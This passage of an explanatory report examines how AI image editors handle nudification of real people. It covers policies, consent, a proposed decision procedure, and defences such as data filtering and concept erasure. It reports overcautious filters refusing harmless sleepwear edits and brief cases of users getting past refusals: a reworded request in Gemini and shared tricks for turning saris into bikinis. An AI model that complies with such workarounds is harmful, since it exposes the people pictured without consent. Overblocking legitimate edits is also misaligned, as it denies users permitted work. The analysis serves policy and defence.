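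| Are minors treated differently? | No sexualised content; a March 2025 ban on editing realistic photos of children, which the 2026 documents neither repeat nor lift | No sexualised content; users under 18 cannot edit images | Filters and tests for CSAM; no rule stated for ordinary edits |

Google's published rules don't mention swimwear, but its image editor may still refuse it. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone who worked in lingerie and sleepwear reported that the editor had begun refusing product pictures, and that even a text request mentioning a nightgown failed. Another developer, who was building a virtual try-on feature from users' own photos, said that office wear and hiking clothes worked but sleepwear and beachwear often didn't. A third guessed that Google was nervous after the Grok scandal. Three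 complaints can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the editor was stricter than the published rules.

Asking a company in advance whether a use is allowed doesn't help much. In *Content policy clarification*, a developer named Julie wanted to turn photos of real children into illustrations for a printed product, with their parents' consent, and asked Google whether its policy allowed this. She was told that Google does not approve individual uses. OpenAI's policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider who tests its editor for unstated limits risks breaking that rule.

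### OpenAI's shift away from blanket refusals

OpenAI used to forbid much more. It first barred users of its image generator DALL-E from editing human faces. It lifted that ban in September 2022 after improving its filters, The Verge reported, which let users change a person's clothes or hairstyle. OpenAI still tried to block every picture of a public figure in its DALL-E models.

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator, 4o image generation, to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could now depict adult public figures under the same safeguards that applied to uploaded photos of people, and public figures could opt out.

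Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the reasoning that month in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing specific real-world harms. Jang argued that employees of an AI lab should not decide what other people may create, and that people should not have to justify small everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case. Refusals also do harm that nobody sees, because the good uses they prevent never happen.

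In one of her examples, the earlier model lacked clear guidelines and refused requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. That is a good argument against treating the request as an insult to heavy people in general, but it leaves out whether the person in the photo minds having a heavier body fabricated for them. Rhiannon Morgan objected to a change to her own body, her smoothed skin, and no rule about offensive content would have flagged that edit.

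The opt-out has a similar gap. Jang preferred it because OpenAI would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. A reader commenting on her post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. An opt-out makes sense for someone the model can draw from a name alone. But a private person may never learn that a former classmate has uploaded their picture, and the model can edit it without knowing who they are.

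OpenAI loosened only some of its rules. Jang wrote in her post that it had chosen stronger protections wherever a decision involved minors, and the company kept its ban on sexual deepfakes. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI also promised "heightened restrictions", particularly on nudity, whenever a request included a photo of a real person. This was sensible, because Jang's case for adjusting policies after launch is weaker for intimate images than for tasteless jokes. By the time the company changes a rule, a fake nude may already have reached everyone the victim knows.

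### Refusing the photograph

OpenAI was more cautious with video six months later. When it launched Sora 2, its video generator, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person and blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. People opted in through a feature called cameos, which let them make their likeness available and control its use. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives misuse of people's likenesses as one reason for the caution.

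With an upload ban, nobody has to judge how much skin is too much or guess what the user intends. But the ban also blocks harmless uses, such as making a birthday video from a family photo. A filter that looks for realistic people can't easily distinguish real people from invented ones. In *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that Sora rejected a picture of an invented person made with DALL-E, OpenAI's own image generator.

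OpenAI applied a similar ban to still photos of children. At the March 2025 launch, users could generate a realistic image of a child from text but could not edit a realistic photo of one. OpenAI treated a picture of a parent with a child as a picture of a child and tuned its age classifier to put doubtful cases in the same category, so users could not edit photos of some young-looking adults either. Adobe may have done something similar with the test version of its Firefly video tool. When the tool rejected a photo from MortimerCat (2025), another member of Adobe's forum, not an employee, said it would not animate images it identified as containing children.

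Google's published rules restrict image editing by the user's age. *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* states that nobody under 18 can edit images. *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025) extended image generation to younger people with school accounts, who can refine their pictures through follow-up requests but can't edit them directly. These limits keep a 15-year-old from altering a classmate's photo in Gemini, but they don't apply to an adult who uploads the same photo. For that adult, the only written limit specific to children is the ban on sexualising or exploiting children.

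### Who gives consent, and when

OpenAI opened Sora to photos of real people in March 2026. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) allowed users to upload photos of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. Someone who wants a fake nude of a former partner will presumably be willing to lie about consent, so the attestation could only make careless users think and give OpenAI grounds to punish dishonest ones. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with cameos, and stricter limits still where a person looked young.

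Cameos, by then renamed characters, gave much better evidence of consent. The person shown decided who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete every video they appeared in, including other people's drafts, and could turn on a setting that limited major changes to their appearance. But only people who had signed up had these protections. OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after it announced the attestation rule, so there was little time to learn whether that rule worked.

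Neither method works for people who have died. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that OpenAI added restrictions in October 2025, after the actor Bryan Cranston led a protest over celebrity likenesses in Sora. OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures if their estates agreed. Bernice King, Martin Luther King's daughter, said, "Please stop."

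Google addresses consent mainly after the edit. Its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, but users do not have to show consent before they upload a photo. On a product page, *Nano Banana 2.1 is here*, Google encourages users to combine two photos or turn favourite pictures into figurines. Since April 2026 Gemini has also been able to use pictures of people from a user's Google Photos library. According to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, the user must first give Google access to the collection, which is not the same as consent from the friends in the pictures.

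Someone who finds that a Gemini user has altered their likeness can file a complaint with Google, but victims under 18 can't use this form. The person complaining must sign in with a personal Google account and pass a selfie check, which confirms that they are the person shown. The form won't accept a picture that Google's system classifies as made elsewhere. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account of whoever made the image, but removing the image from the web requires a separate request. The selfie check is a reasonable defence against false complaints, but the process depends on victims finding the picture themselves.

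### A refused name and an accepted photo

In 2025 Gemini was stricter about requests that named a person than about requests that included their photo. Hillary Grigonis tested this for Digital Camera World in *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo*. When she asked for a picture of Donald Trump without uploading a photo, Gemini refused and cited a policy against depicting recognisable people. When she uploaded his official portrait, it produced a new picture of him. The next day it refused the same request with the portrait, but a reworded request still produced a close likeness.

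This is backwards for private people, who are at risk from their photos rather than their names. It also seems accidental. Google's published policies contain no general ban on depicting recognisable people, and a chatbot's explanation of its refusal is poor evidence of what the company has decided.

By December 2025, Google no longer refused names, at least in Nano Banana Pro. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested the model for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, using text requests based on false claims. Nine of the requests involved public figures, including Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the model depicted them every time. Google had thus removed the mismatch between names and photos by accepting names rather than refusing photos. Its newer models may behave differently. By contrast,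 Chomnalez and Rubinson say Midjourney blocked all requests for images of Trump and Joe Biden before the 2024 American election, though that block didn't protect anyone else.

### Rules about the result, the change and the purpose

Under the Gemini guidelines on sexual material, whether an image is allowed depends on the finished picture. This makes the rule simple for a reviewer to apply, but it ignores what the person was wearing before. The 2026 paper *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* describes cases where this matters. Grok users asked for women to be undressed and sometimes received pictures of them in small bikinis instead, which the paper counts as cases where the tool did not fully succeed. For a woman who had posted a photo of herself in a coat, the bikini picture still exposed more of her body without her consent. The paper also notes that xAI had promised to suspend users for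 such requests, but that little had been done. xAI changed its rules in January 2026.

Judging only the result can also block harmless edits. In *Image Generation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that uploading a photo triggered much stricter rules, which were applied only to the output and not to the requested change. The user's example was removing a man from the background of a holiday picture. If the people in the foreground are in swimwear, a filter could reject the edited picture for skin that was already visible in the original.

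OpenAI has since described a check for Images 2.5 that considers the change, analysing the uploaded photo and the request together to look for "malicious edits". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks on requests and images but not this combined analysis. Comparing the image before and after the edit is the best way to distinguish the coat from the beach photo, and the EU's exposure test works on the same principle. However, a rule that measured only exposure would miss a face swap onto a photo that is already nude. A rule based on change also has no original to compare when a user asks for a celebrity by name.

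Black Forest Labs had its testers classify a picture as potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) by considering, among other things, whether it showed someone in a state of undress and whether that person was still identifiable from the request, the uploaded photo or general knowledge. These criteria catch face swaps, but they would also flag a consenting adult's picture of herself.

Black Forest Labs' own licences also prohibit unlawful misuse and require whoever runs the model to filter it. But the company released its smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the software. For those models, the company relies on the law and on what it trained the models not to draw.

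Google's ban on sexually explicit content depends partly on purpose, since its example is content created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Purpose can distinguish a medical illustration from pornography when the two show the same anatomy, but a company rarely knows the user's purpose. A lingerie retailer and a stalker can upload similar photos with identical requests, and either can claim to be making art. Knowing the user's purpose also doesn't help when the model uncovers someone without being asked, as Nano Banana Pro did with the reporter from The Verge.

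## How to decide borderline edits

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman in a sari and asks an image editor to put her in a bikini. The EU's ban and the written rules of OpenAI and Google don't settle whether to allow this, so whoever runs the product has to decide. The seven questions below, drawn from legal texts, philosophical arguments and surveys, are one way to make that decision. No legislature or company has adopted them in this form, and nobody has tested them as a set.

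The questions begin with what a service can detect in a picture and end with what it has to take on trust. Consent matters most, but it comes last because software can seldom check it.

1. Is the person identifiable? Assume so for any uploaded photo of a real person. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, explains that the EU ban takes its test from data-protection law, under which a name or a location can identify someone as well as a face can. The philosopher Claire Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, adds that some features are recognisable only to people who know the person well. If the picture shows nobody real, the service's general rules on nudity apply, but the question about age still needs an answer.

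2. Could the person be a minor? If so, the service leaves the clothing alone or replaces it with everyday clothes, refuses anything sexual in any style, and ignores claims of consent. This follows the laws on CSAM, and Benn's argument that children cannot consent to sexual images and parents cannot do it for them. The user may be a child too. Chad Steel of George Mason University surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 55.3 per cent had made at least one "nudified" image, The Jerusalem Post reports.

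3. What must the model invent? Where a request leaves the clothing open, the model may fill the gap with skin, as Lensa did in its topless avatars. The service should therefore list the hidden parts that the edit needs and say in its instruction to the model what covers them.

4. Does exposure increase over the upload? The European Union counts only intimate parts. A product rule can count the whole body, including hair under a headscarf, and compare the result with every photo of that person the user supplied. This catches face swaps, because the colleague was dressed in her own portrait even if the pornographic still was nude from the start. Bare forearms or knees are a small increase. Swimwear, underwear, see-through cloth and the loss of religious dress are large ones. An upload that already shows intimate parts goes straight to the question about consent.

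5. Is the pose or setting sexual? Benn borrows a test from another philosopher, Michael Rea: material is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it that way. A bikini photo can pass in a holiday album and fail on a hard-core website. An editor doesn't know where the picture will go, so it has to judge by the pose, the surroundings and the wording of the request.

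6. Is the result realistic? The EU and English definitions both depend on some form of realism. Here it has a smaller role. A comic-book style can excuse a superhero's tight costume, but it doesn't excuse nudity or a sexual pose.

7. Is there evidence of consent? The EU requires consent to be explicit and specific to the generation. Philosophers give a similar criterion: Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that people have authority over who does what with their likeness. A ticked box is weak evidence. A live selfie that matches the upload is much better, though it works only when the user is the person shown.

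The answers lead to one of four responses. The service makes the edit if nothing about it is sexual and any extra skin is what ordinary clothes would show. If the request is innocent but doesn't specify the clothing, the service makes the edit and keeps the person covered. This is a safe completion, an acceptable version of a risky request. The service asks a question when a truthful answer would change what it should do. It refuses if the edit would show an identifiable person nude, in a sexual pose or far less dressed than in the upload, and there is no good evidence that the person agreed.

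Keeping a person covered means generating clothes from the start. Black bars over a nude body are a poor substitute. Benn writes that The Wall Street Journal put bars on one of Sally Mann's family photographs, and Mann complained that the censorship had made it look faintly pornographic.

### Edits that need only ordinary clothes

A figurine or cartoon made from a headshot needs a body, and the person has to be recognisable or there is no point in making it. The service can go ahead as long as the figure is dressed. If the photo shows a shirt collar, the figurine gets a shirt and trousers. A request to turn a colleague into a "warrior princess" could easily produce an image of the colleague in a metal bikini, so the service should prompt the model for full armour.

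A full-length portrait is the same request in a realistic style, and a bad guess does more damage because it looks like a photograph. A headshot that ends at bare shoulders is harder to decide, because the sitter may be wearing a strapless dress or a towel and the image doesn't show which. A top that covers the chest is the right completion in both cases.

A request to remove someone's coat is rarely a request to undress them, though it can sound like one. If a hem or neckline shows, the model can extend that garment, and if nothing shows, it can add a plain jumper. It makes sense to ask the user what was under the coat when they are likely to care whether the edit matches it. If the user answers "nothing", the request has become nudification and the service refuses.

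### A sari, a headscarf and the limits of measuring skin

In late 2025, Reddit users shared ways of getting Gemini and ChatGPT to turn clothing such as a sari into swimwear, according to Legal Service India. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) describes how one user asked to see a woman in a bikini and another promptly made and shared the picture.

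Under the procedure, the service refuses because the woman is identifiable, the result would look real and show far more of her body than the upload did, and nobody has asked her. If the user wanted a beach scene, the service can put her on a beach in the sari.

A woman photographed in a sari chose to be seen in it, and an edit that puts her in a bikini overrides that choice, even if bikinis are ordinary and no reasonable person is shamed by one. The model can still change a swimsuit in a photo for another of the same cut.

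Removing a headscarf is harder to classify because it may bare only hair. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris* (2026) describes an account with more than 180,000 followers that told Grok to remove three women's hijabs and dress the women in revealing party outfits. The resulting picture showed them with loose hair and partly see-through dresses, and it drew over 700,000 views. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, told Soares that some Muslim women may experience the removal of a hijab as a serious violation of privacy even when the image isn't sexually explicit. Belén Luna Sanz, a campaigner for women's digital rights, said that ideas of what is intimate differ between cultures and individuals.

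*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) examines how gender norms, family dynamics and cultural taboos shape the harm deepfakes cause. Its participants rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment and described them as dangerous and easy to weaponise. The study supports the claim that context changes the harm, but participants were discussing deepfakes in general, so it does not show how much a missing headscarf matters.

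The procedure counts hair under a headscarf as covered on purpose, so the service refuses to remove the scarf from somebody else's photo. The rule protects what the person in the photo chose to cover, whether or not the reason is religious, and a woman can still remove her own scarf in a picture of herself. This answers the objection that a product with users everywhere shouldn't enforce one religion's idea of modesty. Another objection is that software can't tell a hijab from a scarf worn against the wind. When the garment is ambiguous, the service can ask, so a mistake only means that the user answers one unnecessary question.

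Measuring exposure is practical because two reviewers can compare the before and after pictures and usually agree, an advantage EU legislators evidently valued. But some of the worst edits expose no skin. Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women* links to reports of such images. WIRED reports that in 2024 an account called DignifAI gained more than 50,000 followers by adding clothes to photos of women and removing their tattoos. Reviewers who measured only exposure would allow all of these edits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told WIRED that the edits to religious dress seemed to be "deliberately skirting the boundaries". She thought they were in some ways worse than explicit edits because they are subtle, and that they reflected men's wish to control what women look like.

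Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that anyone who accepts online sex work cannot consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If that is right, this procedure gives too much weight to bare skin.

Benn offers a partial answer. A relative can consent to surgery on an unconscious patient but not to sex or a sexual image on the patient's behalf, so consent seems to work differently where sex is involved. That justifies a stricter rule for sexual edits, but it gives no reason to allow a picture of a real woman being beaten. A service needs a separate rule against violence and humiliation, based on the wording of the request and who the target is. If the exposure question also had to cover these, the procedure would lose the only part that people can apply without arguing.

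### Editing oneself

If a woman asks to see herself in a swimsuit and a stranger asks for the same picture of her, the two requests differ only in whether she has consented. In a Lawfare interview with Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who studies intimate-image abuse, the interviewer contrasted a nude that someone chose to make and upload with an image of a clothed person whom somebody else has put in "a potentially dicey image situation". A filter that checks only for nudity would block the first image and allow the second.

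If consent is the criterion, a service needs some way to know whether the person in the photo gave it. Benn argues that agreeing to a website's terms doesn't count, because people click through them without being informed and often can't practically refuse. Those terms also bind the user, who may not be the person in the photo. Semenzin wants whoever makes or shares an image to prove that they had consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it. Legal Service India calls for clear consent checks before anyone edits a real person's identity. Requiring those checks for every holiday photo with a stranger in the background would make ordinary photo editing nearly impossible.

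It is more workable to demand evidence only when the edit would do damage if the user were lying. Let $p$ be the chance that the person shown has not agreed, $B$ the benefit of the edit when they have, and $H$ the harm when they haven't. Making the edit is worthwhile if $(1-p)B > pH$, which is the same as

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

For a new hairstyle, the harm $H$ from a false picture is small, so the user's word is enough. If a false swimwear picture does a hundred times as much harm as a genuine one does good, the service should make the edit only when the chance $p$ that the picture would be false is below about 1 per cent. Asking "Is this you?" can't reduce $p$ that far, because people misusing someone else's photo will say yes. Matching the photo to a selfie might. The figure of a hundred is only an illustration, and no survey has measured the real one, but the inequality shows why asking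 is enough for a hairstyle and not for swimwear.

So a swimwear try-on goes ahead if the selfie matches and the person is clearly an adult. Honest users still have to hand over a face scan to try on a bikini, and people without a working camera can't use the feature. That is the kind of unseen loss that worried OpenAI's Joanne Jang. A shop can reduce this burden by showing the swimsuit on an invented model with the customer's build, which requires no selfie. The match also can't detect whether someone beside the customer is pressuring her.

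Slimming and muscle edits usually need none of this. Commercial studios were already narrowing waists in Victorian portraits, and Benn cites retouching manuals from 1898 and 1908 that recommend it. The service should make the edit and explicitly tell the model to leave the person's shirt on, since Google's editor has removed a man's shirt unasked. When the photo shows somebody other than the user, the edit may hurt that person, as the smoothing of Rhiannon Morgan's skin hurt her. But a service can't question everybody who tidies up a group photo, so it should refuse these edits only when the wording of the request shows an intent to mock.

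Realistic edits that make a woman look pregnant need more care because her employer or family may believe she is. A rule about how much skin is visible would not address this harm. If the photo shows the user, the service makes the edit but keeps the user clothed. If it shows someone else, the service can ask what the picture is for. A user who lies will get past that question, but one who planned a prank may reconsider.

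How a service should handle a surgery preview depends on the body part. Previewing a new nose involves no nudity, so the service should make the edit. A preview of breast surgery in a general-purpose editor should keep the patient in a T-shirt. An unclothed preview belongs in a clinic's own system, where staff can record the explicit consent that the European Union requires. If the uploaded photo is already topless, reshaping what it shows adds no exposure, so the decision depends on whether the patient herself is asking. For any body part, the service should tell the patient that the picture is only a plausible guess, because the model has no information about her tissue or her surgeon.

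### A nude painting of a colleague

Someone uploads a colleague's staff photo and asks for a nude "in the classical style". She is identifiable and fully dressed in the photo, and there is no sign that she agreed, so the service refuses. It can offer a portrait in the same style that shows her in a velvet gown. The user will probably object that the nude is art.

EU law gives that objection some support by exempting non-realistic artistic nudes. Kirkpatrick also defends artists' freedom to use real people. He argues that a hobbyist who paints a celebrity in oils from a public photo, or an animator who draws a crude caricature of a politician, does not wrong the person shown, because the artist's own skill and perception produce the image. In his view, an AI system instead processes the person's features as raw material, which he calls simulation. He would therefore permit the hobbyist's painting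 but condemn one made by AI without the celebrity's consent, even if it carried a watermark.

Kirkpatrick's argument explains why a style setting shouldn't unlock nudity, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for products. The colleague would see much the same picture whether a person or a machine had painted it, and she might feel no better about the one painted by a person. By his argument, the harmless figurine also seems wrong, since a model processes her face to make that too. Kirkpatrick concedes that he has reached a stalemate with readers who feel nothing is wrong with a deepfake that stays private.

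Benn points out that photographers have always altered their pictures, and that phone filters can now make a picture look hand-drawn before anyone takes it. If a filter on a pornographic photo doesn't remove the need for the subject's consent, it is hard to see why an oil-paint effect would. Benn accepts that the link to the person can become too weak to matter, for example if an artist takes a figure's skin colour from one pixel of somebody's photo, but Benn doesn't say where that point is. An image with a recognisable face is still strongly linked to the person.

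Sources disagree about how far the harm depends on realism. The Jakarta Post's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (2026) stresses that a lifelike fake can leave the person feeling violated even though she knows it is false. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) argues that the central harm lies in the sexualised depiction itself, not in deception. The experience of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub supports both views. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) recounts how a fake pornographic video of her spread online. She could tell at once that it wasn't her, but she still ended up in hospital with palpitations and began to censor what she posted.

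A related dispute is whether an invented body violates the person's sexual privacy, though both views lead to a refusal here. BOOM's *Why deepfake porn harms victims even though it's not really them* says that a generic invented body reveals nothing personal, so making one doesn't violate sexual privacy, though it may still be wrong. The article also warns that treating fakes as revealing makes them more harmful. Keren-Paz, a law professor at Sheffield, replies in effect that if the look of someone's naked body is private, so is every guess about it, true or false. The first view fits the way the models work, but the second gives victims a better legal remedy because they needn't discuss their real bodies in court.

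Reviewers shouldn't approve the request because they think the result would be good art. *The psychology behind why some people want to censor classic nude art* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a finding by psychologists led by Kim Awa that people's moral values shape how they judge painted nudes. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same painting because their values differ. They can more easily agree on whether the colleague is recognisable. Artists can still create painted nudes of invented people and new versions of a Venus that already hangs in a museum. A painter whose sitter has consented does lose out, and will need a tool that can record that consent.

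The user may also promise to keep the picture private. Keren-Paz would not make people pay damages for creating a fake purely for their own use, but would hold them strictly liable if it got out. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, who judged fakes of a partner worse than fakes of a celebrity, and fakes for personal use less unacceptable than fakes for distribution. But when Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves, the respondents strongly opposed making them as well as sharing them. A company also has reason to disregard the promise because it can't stop users from forwarding a file they have downloaded.

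### Giorgia Meloni in lingerie

On 5 May 2026 the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, reposted an AI-generated picture of herself sitting on a bed in lingerie, one of several AI-generated pictures of her circulating online. She joked that whoever made it had improved her looks, then wrote, "I can defend myself. Many others cannot." Eurovision News Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* (2026) traced the post to a Facebook user in Naples with 2,300 followers.

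Euronews (2026) reports that Meloni had already sued two men for €100,000 in 2024 over fake videos of her on an American pornography site. Her government later made causing "unjust harm" with a deepfake a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison.

An editor following the procedure would have refused to make the picture, because it realistically shows a recognisable woman in underwear, in a sexual setting, without her consent. Her public office doesn't weaken the case for refusing, although the lingerie may have covered enough to keep the image outside the EU's ban.

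The facts don't support defending the pictures of Meloni as satire. She said that an opponent had passed them off as real, and some people evidently believed they were. Euronews quotes one reaction, that her appearance was "shameful and unworthy of the institutional role she holds".

Another user could still ask for the same image and label it a joke, and the law strongly protects jokes about politicians. Keren-Paz discusses two cases that make it hard to sue for defamation over such images, *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) in the United States and *Charleston v. NGN* (1995) in England. In both, viewers would not have taken the material as fact. A company's mistaken refusals also do the most damage when they block political speech.

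Keren-Paz tests the defence on a leaflet for a 2015 rock concert in Israel that showed Ayelet Shaked, a right-wing member of parliament, half undressed and wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. The armband was fair comment, "if vile", because it attacked her politics. But the undressing attacked her as a woman and relied on a double standard about sexuality that men in politics seldom face. The leaflet would have made its political point without the nudity. A service can apply the same test by asking whether a joke would still work if the politician were clothed. If it would, the service draws the politician fully dressed, for example as a puppet or a Roman emperor.

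A few jokes need nakedness, such as those about an emperor with no clothes. A cartoon can imply it by drawing the person wearing a barrel. Anyone who wants to show more can draw it by hand, but that alternative is less useful if most people now make their pictures with tools from a handful of companies.

Labelling the image as satire would not remove the harm. Keren-Paz cites an experiment in which people thought worse of someone after satire than after direct criticism, and a survey whose respondents still considered deepfakes harmful and blameworthy when they were labelled as fake. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) lists Kamala Harris, Claudia Sheinbaum and Ursula von der Leyen among the other targets and reports that sexualised fakes are discouraging women from politics. Eurovision News Spotlight notes that sexual fakes of male leaders are rare.

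WIRED reports that in January 2026, while other users were using Grok to undress women in photos, Elon Musk had it produce a picture of himself in a bikini. The procedure allows that edit as an exception because he asked for it himself.

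## Training models against nudification and protecting photographs from editing

A hosted service can refuse to edit a photo of a colleague to make them look nude, but nobody else sees the request when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer. Developers therefore also try to make the model itself bad at drawing nudity, by selecting its training data and by retraining it afterwards. Other researchers have tried to alter photographs so that models can't edit them properly.

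### Filtering the training data

Developers can act earliest by deleting sexual pictures from the data before training. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion releases provide a rough, unplanned test of this. The company trained the 1.x versions on barely filtered web pictures in 2022, filtered out adult content for version 2.0 that November, and seems to have gone back to including sexual content for SDXL in July 2023. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had shared 37,075 variants tagged as sexual for the 1.x models, 186 for 2.x and 19,015 for SDXL on Civitai, a site for exchanging image models.

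The fall to 186 exaggerates the effect, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. There were 49 sexual variants for every 100 non-sexual ones for 1.x, 20 for 2.x and 69 for SDXL. The drop is still large, and together with the rebound it fits filtering as the cause, though Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in design or in users' tastes may have contributed. Users who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1, so although the counts show that people avoided the filtered model for sexual pictures, we can't tell from them whether anyone made fewer fake nudes.

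Removing sexual pictures from a training set still leaves material that helps a model draw them. A model can learn a good deal about skin and bodies from beach photos and anatomical drawings, and Black Forest Labs warns that users may combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Mistral AI, a French developer, acknowledges that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, so child-safety groups recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content.

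Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested that advice. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in training data. The best caught about 94 per cent of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. They then trained models with and without the filter. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested whether the models could generate a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. The filtered models still produced one with high probability within 12 attempts.

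Repeated attempts explain much of this. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of producing a harmful image, 12 attempts have a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one. A filter that only makes such images less likely therefore leaves the person in the photo exposed to anyone who keeps trying.

The filter also had side effects. The models struggled to draw playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". Nichol and colleagues had once gone further by removing all people from a model's training data. They could not get the model to draw a person. This prevents nudification but makes the model useless for portraits.

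### Fine-tuning against nudity

After the main training, a developer can fine-tune a model, training it further on chosen examples so that it stops producing certain pictures. Black Forest Labs says on the NVIDIA page for its editor FLUX.1 Kontext that it first filtered sexual content out of the training data. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to stop the model from producing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether from a written prompt or by editing an uploaded photo.

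Outside testers tried to elicit such images from 21 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. The company used the tests to find weaknesses to work on, and commissioned a final outside test of the versions it proposed to release. It described their resilience as "very high" but didn't give a failure rate or say which examples it had used for the fine-tuning.

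Black Forest Labs disclosed more about its later FLUX.2 models, reporting that this stage removed 77 to 98 per cent of the vulnerabilities in earlier checkpoints. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the document that accompanies one of these models, lists tests with text alone, with one uploaded picture and with several. Tests with several pictures matter because an editor can merge people from different photos.

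FLUX.2's testers also recorded that the model avoided bad results by sometimes ignoring the request and sometimes cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. Any of these protects the person shown, but a customer who only wanted a different swimsuit and gets a picture cropped at the neck has been falsely refused without an explanation.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a more specific kind of retraining that changes a model's weights so that prompts for one concept, such as nudity, no longer produce images of it. Researchers have mostly developed it on text-to-image models like Stable Diffusion, which learn to predict the noise added to an image.

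The method of Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, shows how this works. Take a noisy picture $z_t$ and a frozen copy of the original model. Let $\varepsilon_0(z_t, c)$ be the noise that this copy predicts when it also receives the text $c$, here words for nudity, and $\varepsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)$ its prediction with no text. The difference between the two is what the words contribute. The training target reverses that contribution:

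$$\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing) - \lambda\,\big[\varepsilon_0(z_t,c) - \varepsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. A second copy of the model, with weights $\theta$, then learns to match the target by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \varepsilon^* \rVert^2$$

After such training, the words for nudity steer the picture away from nudity, but the model has not been taught what to draw instead. *VisualErase* (2026) addresses that gap by training with 109 clothed counterparts of nude pictures, each with the same person, pose and scene, which comes close to building safe completion into the weights.

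Most published success rates for erasure depend on NudeNet, a program that detects body parts, so they should be read with care. Li and colleagues count a picture as a failure if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits, bellies and men's chests, which means that a picture of someone in a sleeveless top can count as nudity.

*ScaleErasure* (2026) counts the body parts detected in pictures generated from a standard set of risky prompts. The original model's pictures produced 1,042 detections, of which 711 were armpits, bellies and feet. An older erasure method called UCE cut the total to 646, but detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and of genitals from 3 to 22. The method that *ScaleErasure* proposes cut the total to 182 and female breasts to 33. It also cut bellies from 195 to 18. That may be welcome on risky prompts, but a benchmark like this rewards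 a model for covering everybody up, and a summer dress leaves the arms and sometimes the armpits bare.

Researchers usually use FID to check whether a method has damaged a model's ordinary pictures. FID compares the model's pictures with real photographs, and lower scores are better. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) offers a mild and a strong version of its method. The strong version left fewer exposed regions than the mild one (180 compared with 224), but its FID was worse (29.64 compared with 27.33). Because FID covers everyday scenes in general, it could miss a model that had become bad at drawing shoulders.

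*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses a more relevant check, which removes the explicit word from a prompt such as "a nude person" and tests whether the model can still draw a person. It also found that erasure can work with one sample of starting noise and fail with another, so a single clean picture is weak evidence that the erasure is reliable.

All these tests start from written prompts, so they don't measure what an erased model does with a photograph of a clothed person, which is what matters to someone whose picture is online.

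### What later fine-tuning does to erasure

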